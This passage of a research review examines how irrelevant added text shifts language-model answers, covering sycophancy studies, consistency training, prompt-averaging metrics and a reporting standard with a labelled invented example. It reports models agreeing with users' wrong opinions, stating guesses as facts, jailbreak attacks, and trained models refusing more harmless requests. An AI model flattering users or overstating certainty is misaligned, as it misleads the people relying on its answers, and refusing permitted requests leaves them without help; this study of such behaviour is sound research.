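Honesty is more directly at stake when a model states a guess as a fact. Suppose its answers to the bare question split evenly between the two clubs, but it replies "Napoli came second" with no sign of doubt. If it internally represents its uncertainty, this reply misreports that uncertainty, even though the model has no belief about which club came second. "I'm not sure, but possibly Napoli" would be just as inaccurate but more honest. MASK can't detect this difference because it counts a statement as a lie only when the model has a consistent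 belief.

### When the added text supplies a motive

Unlike random letters, a user's opinion gives the model a possible reason to misreport, because agreeing may please the user. The opinion is also some evidence about the answer, so a changed answer could be a false report or a changed belief.

Researchers disagree about whether a changed answer is a sign of dishonesty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats the model's answer to the bare question as its true belief, and calls it "sycophantic lying" when the model changes that answer to match the view of a user who claims expertise. That label assumes that the belief stayed the same. But a different answer from a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics is a reason to reconsider, and some of the changes may also be chance variation on questions where the model had no settled answer.

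Shapira and colleagues tested the motive more directly. They told four leading models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both groups of prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. If the models had agreed with the user only to please them, while believing otherwise, the effect should have been smaller when only the grader would see the answer. When the user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

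These results are more consistent with the model changing its answer to the question than with it giving a false report, but they don't rule out a habit of agreeing. Training on users' ratings could teach a model to agree with whatever a user says, and it might keep doing so when no user is watching. The findings in *When Truth Is Overridden* fit that possibility better.

In that study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's unsupported wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The rate differed by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be experts. A model weighing the user's opinion as evidence should have agreed with the experts more often.

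Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they found the 1,000 weights (learned numerical settings), out of billions, that contributed most to following users' unsupported claims, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, including when the correction was right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore share part of their mechanism.

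## What makes answers more stable, and what should an evaluation report?

Developers can try to reduce how often irrelevant text changes a model's answers. This helps users, who usually ask a question once, in one form. Evaluators can also make the measurement fairer, so that a score doesn't depend on one arbitrary form of each question, but this doesn't help users.

### Reasoning before answering

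In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for an answer with a brief explanation. When they asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step instead, its answers were more stable on all four benchmarks. Each cell gives the figure with a brief explanation, then the figure with step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on the bare question (%) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 → 81.2 | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
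| GPQA | 57.3 → 64.1 | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 → 4.6 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.4 → 32.2 | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

With reasoning, the worst losses shrank by about two-thirds on MMLU-Pro but only by about a third on SimpleQA. A model can catch a mistake while working through a sum, but a question such as who came second in Group C has no steps to work through. Reasoning also costs more because it makes responses longer. GPT-4.1's responses to bare questions grew by 65% on MMLU-Pro and 86% on SimpleQA.

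For newer models, a little reasoning made answers much more stable, but adding more didn't reliably help. On MMLU-Pro, moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9%. Moving from medium to high effort didn't reduce WTD for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.4 wrote about 60% more reasoning. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The researchers varied effort only on MMLU-Pro, so these results don't show whether reasoning makes models recall facts more consistently.

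Reasoning can make a model's answers less stable when the wording changes. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models each question in several equivalent wordings. Switching on reasoning in the Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on the original MMLU wordings by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions they got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

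### Removing the irrelevant text

Another approach is to filter irrelevant text out of the prompt before the model answers. In the Shakespeare experiment described earlier, removing the passage before Gemma 4 31B rechecked its answers raised accuracy by 3.5 points. That filter was perfect because the researchers knew exactly which text to remove.

A real filter has to judge relevance, and it can delete too little or too much. Any fragment it leaves may still change answers, since ten tokens of random letters were enough to affect GPT-5.4. If it deletes too much, the model loses information it needs. Suppose irrelevant text lowers average accuracy by one percentage point, and a filter deletes an essential detail from 2% of prompts. If the model would have answered most of those prompts correctly, the filter lowers average accuracy overall, even if it prevents many flips. Filtering therefore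 makes most sense when the irrelevant text is easy to recognise.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without some added text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested two versions. Both start with a clean prompt and a "wrapped" prompt, which is the same question plus a remark such as "I like answer A".

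In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to produce that answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity, h, instead. It minimises

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over the model's layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here h₀ is the activity of the original model, before training.

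The table shows, in percent, how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user and how accurately it answered ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoided the wrong answer: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
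| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, gained little and lost 1.2 points of accuracy with BCT and 2.5 with ACT.

Both methods train the model to match its own behaviour on the clean prompt, so neither teaches it new facts. A model that answers "Napoli" to the clean prompt will learn to give that answer more consistently.

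The same methods had their largest side effects when the researchers used them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, with the share falling from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test. The researchers chose the training settings partly for safety, and milder settings had smaller side effects.

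### Does the model also ignore what matters?

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much, and a later experiment shows that this is a real problem. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods. They then took questions that the models got wrong when no answer was suggested, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one.

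Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion, correct or wrong, on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both much less often, and the two drops were about the same size. Across the methods, the drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones was between −2 and +7 percentage points. The models had learned to give suggestions less weight without learning to judge which ones were right.

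The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When it came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of the harmful influence on the test questions. When it came after the answer options, ACT and a method that matches the model's attention patterns removed only 14% to 28%. A developer who tests only the position used in training would miss this drop.

Gupta and colleagues tried adjusting BCT's targets for whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the training. They cite a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, which uses suggestions that are right half the time and rewards correct answers. Models trained this way still did well when the suggestion was right.

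The objection has less force for random letters, because a string like "grfogdm" carries no information the model could need. It applies fully to details about the user, which are irrelevant to some questions but essential to others. Both studies trained models on suggested answers, which carry some evidence, and neither measured INS, so they don't show whether consistency training would prevent the flips that meaningless text causes.

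### Averaging over forms

The simplest way to make a measurement fairer is to ask each question in several forms and average the results. Counterbalancing does this by varying the order of the options. It stops a bias toward option A from distorting the score, but the bias remains in the model and still affects the answers users see.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential case for testing with many prompts. They collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions for tasks that benchmarks normally present with a single instruction. They then tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with smaller tests for the four OpenAI models. For 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically written paraphrases, they found two valid instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. On one task, T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another.

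Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different purposes. Average accuracy over the instructions suits a general comparison of models. Maximum accuracy suits a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product. A third score combines them:

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of only 0.17, so its combined score is 0.32.

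Luck can inflate the maximum score across instructions. Suppose 240 instructions all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each on a separate sample of 100 questions. The best one will score about 64% by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the best-scoring instruction on new questions.

### What an average hides

Imagine two models that both average 60% over many wordings. One gets 60% of the questions right in every wording and never gets the others right. The other gets every question right in 60% of wordings. Faghih and colleagues distinguish such models with two measures. If A is the share of wordings in which a model gets a question right, then for k randomly chosen wordings

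P(at least one right answer) = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ
P(all answers right) = Aᵏ

With five wordings, the first model scores 60% on both measures. The second scores 99% on the first measure and 8% on the second. The second model would suit someone who can check several attempts and keep a correct one, but not someone who asks once and trusts the answer.

Real models differ in this way too. The two measures gave opposite rankings for 53% of 118 pairs of models with averages within two points of each other. On MMLU, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to get all five wordings right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

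Random sampling doesn't explain all of the variation in correctness. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

A score that requires a correct answer to every wording is also sensitive to bad paraphrases. If 2% of wordings change the meaning of the question, about 15% of questions with eight wordings will have at least one faulty wording. People agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the wordings they reviewed, so the problem is probably modest but not negligible.

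### Reliability scores for single cases

A researcher who uses a model to label thousands of documents needs to know which labels to trust. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, borrowed three checks from survey research: changing which letter goes with each option, changing the order of the options, and asking the question in reverse. Three Llama 3.1 models labeled 816 biomedical papers by whether each mainly offered a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. The checks changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of the smallest model's labels. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, still changed more than 5% of its labels on average.

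Li also proposes a reliability score for each document. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of the k categories, and the researcher rescales the probabilities of "yes" so that they add up to 1. The score measures how far the result is from an even spread:

R = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(k × pᵢ)

An R of 0 means that the model can't tell the categories apart. For one paper, the largest model gave the three categories 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12, so R was 0.13. The highest-scoring label was correct, but Li classes the case as low reliability because R was below 0.36. By that threshold, 45.8% of the smallest model's labels were unreliable, compared with 5.0% of the largest model's.

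The score helps decide which labels a person should check first, but it measures confidence rather than correctness. Rescaling can also mislead. If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001, the model has rejected all three categories, yet R is 0.73, which counts as highly reliable. Li's thresholds apply only to three categories, because the highest possible score depends on the number of categories, k. C3, the consistency score described earlier, does not measure correctness either, since a model can be consistently wrong.

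Unstable labels can change a study's conclusions. Li used the labels to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. The 70-billion-parameter model's original labels showed significantly fewer citations for technical advances, but its labels from the reversed question showed no significant difference.

### Has practice followed?

Researchers are actively studying how to test models with many prompts, but this isn't yet standard practice. *Brittlebench* (2026) combines many kinds of prompt change in one test, and reports that changes which preserve meaning can lower average performance by up to about 21%. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined six small models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search, and found that any of the six could rank first, depending on which prompts were chosen. In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues still described benchmarks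 as using one fixed wording for each question.

Two reviews suggest that reporting is uneven, though no survey gives a direct figure for how many evaluations average over prompts. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers 286 papers. Of these, 44% described different prompts and gave results for them, though some may only have been looking for the best prompt. Only 23% mentioned prompting as a threat to the validity of their results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

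Without such estimates, a ranking can look more stable than it is. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they analysed the structure of prompts, then resampled whole prompts to see how the ranking changed. The bottom model kept its place in 99% of resamples, but the top two kept theirs in only 68%. Switching between two reasonable ways of merging repeated runs also changed four of the eight rows.

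### A reporting standard

Professional codes for survey research generally call for publishing the exact questions, how the sample was chosen, when the answers were collected and how many people responded. Model evaluations can follow the same principle. The report below is for an invented evaluation, and all its figures are made up.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model X, one fixed version, 3–5 November 2026; temperature 1; reasoning off |
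| Questions | 500 short factual questions, drawn at random from 4,000 |
| Exact forms | Bare question, or the same question after one unrelated sentence; full text of every prompt published |
| Choice of additions | 20 sentences drawn at random from 200; two people checked them for relevance; none dropped after the results |
| Answer format and grading | Short free-text answer with a stated confidence; a second model graded; people agreed with 98% of 300 grades |
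| Number of answers | 20 per question on each form, one for each sentence on the second form; 20,000 in total |
| Results on the bare question | 62.0% right, 35.0% false, 3.0% no answer |
| Results with a sentence | 61.2% right, 35.7% false, 3.1% no answer |
| Mean change in accuracy | −0.8 points (−2.0 to +0.4) |
| Flips, by the majority of the 20 answers | 24 questions from right to wrong, 19 from wrong to right; about 8 each way expected by chance |
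| INS | 7.0 points observed, noise floor 3.4; 3.6 above the floor (2.6 to 4.6) |
| WTD, worst 10% | 29 points observed, noise floor 14; 15 above the floor (10 to 20) |
| Calibration on the bare question | Average confidence 73%; ECE 0.12; Brier score 0.21 |
| Calibration with a sentence | Average confidence 75%; ECE 0.15; Brier score 0.22 |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling whole questions with all their answers |
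| Limits | One type of addition; no control for length; no rewording |

Model X's usual result changed on 43 questions, about 27 more than chance would produce, and the worst-hit tenth lost 15 points beyond the noise floor. The model also became slightly more confident even though its accuracy fell slightly. A conventional report would give only the 62.0%, and adding the mean change would make the model look robust because the interval includes zero.

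The evaluator should also publish the grade and stated confidence for every answer, with the question and form it belongs to. Other researchers can then recompute the figures, try a different definition of a flip, and see which questions the added sentences affected.
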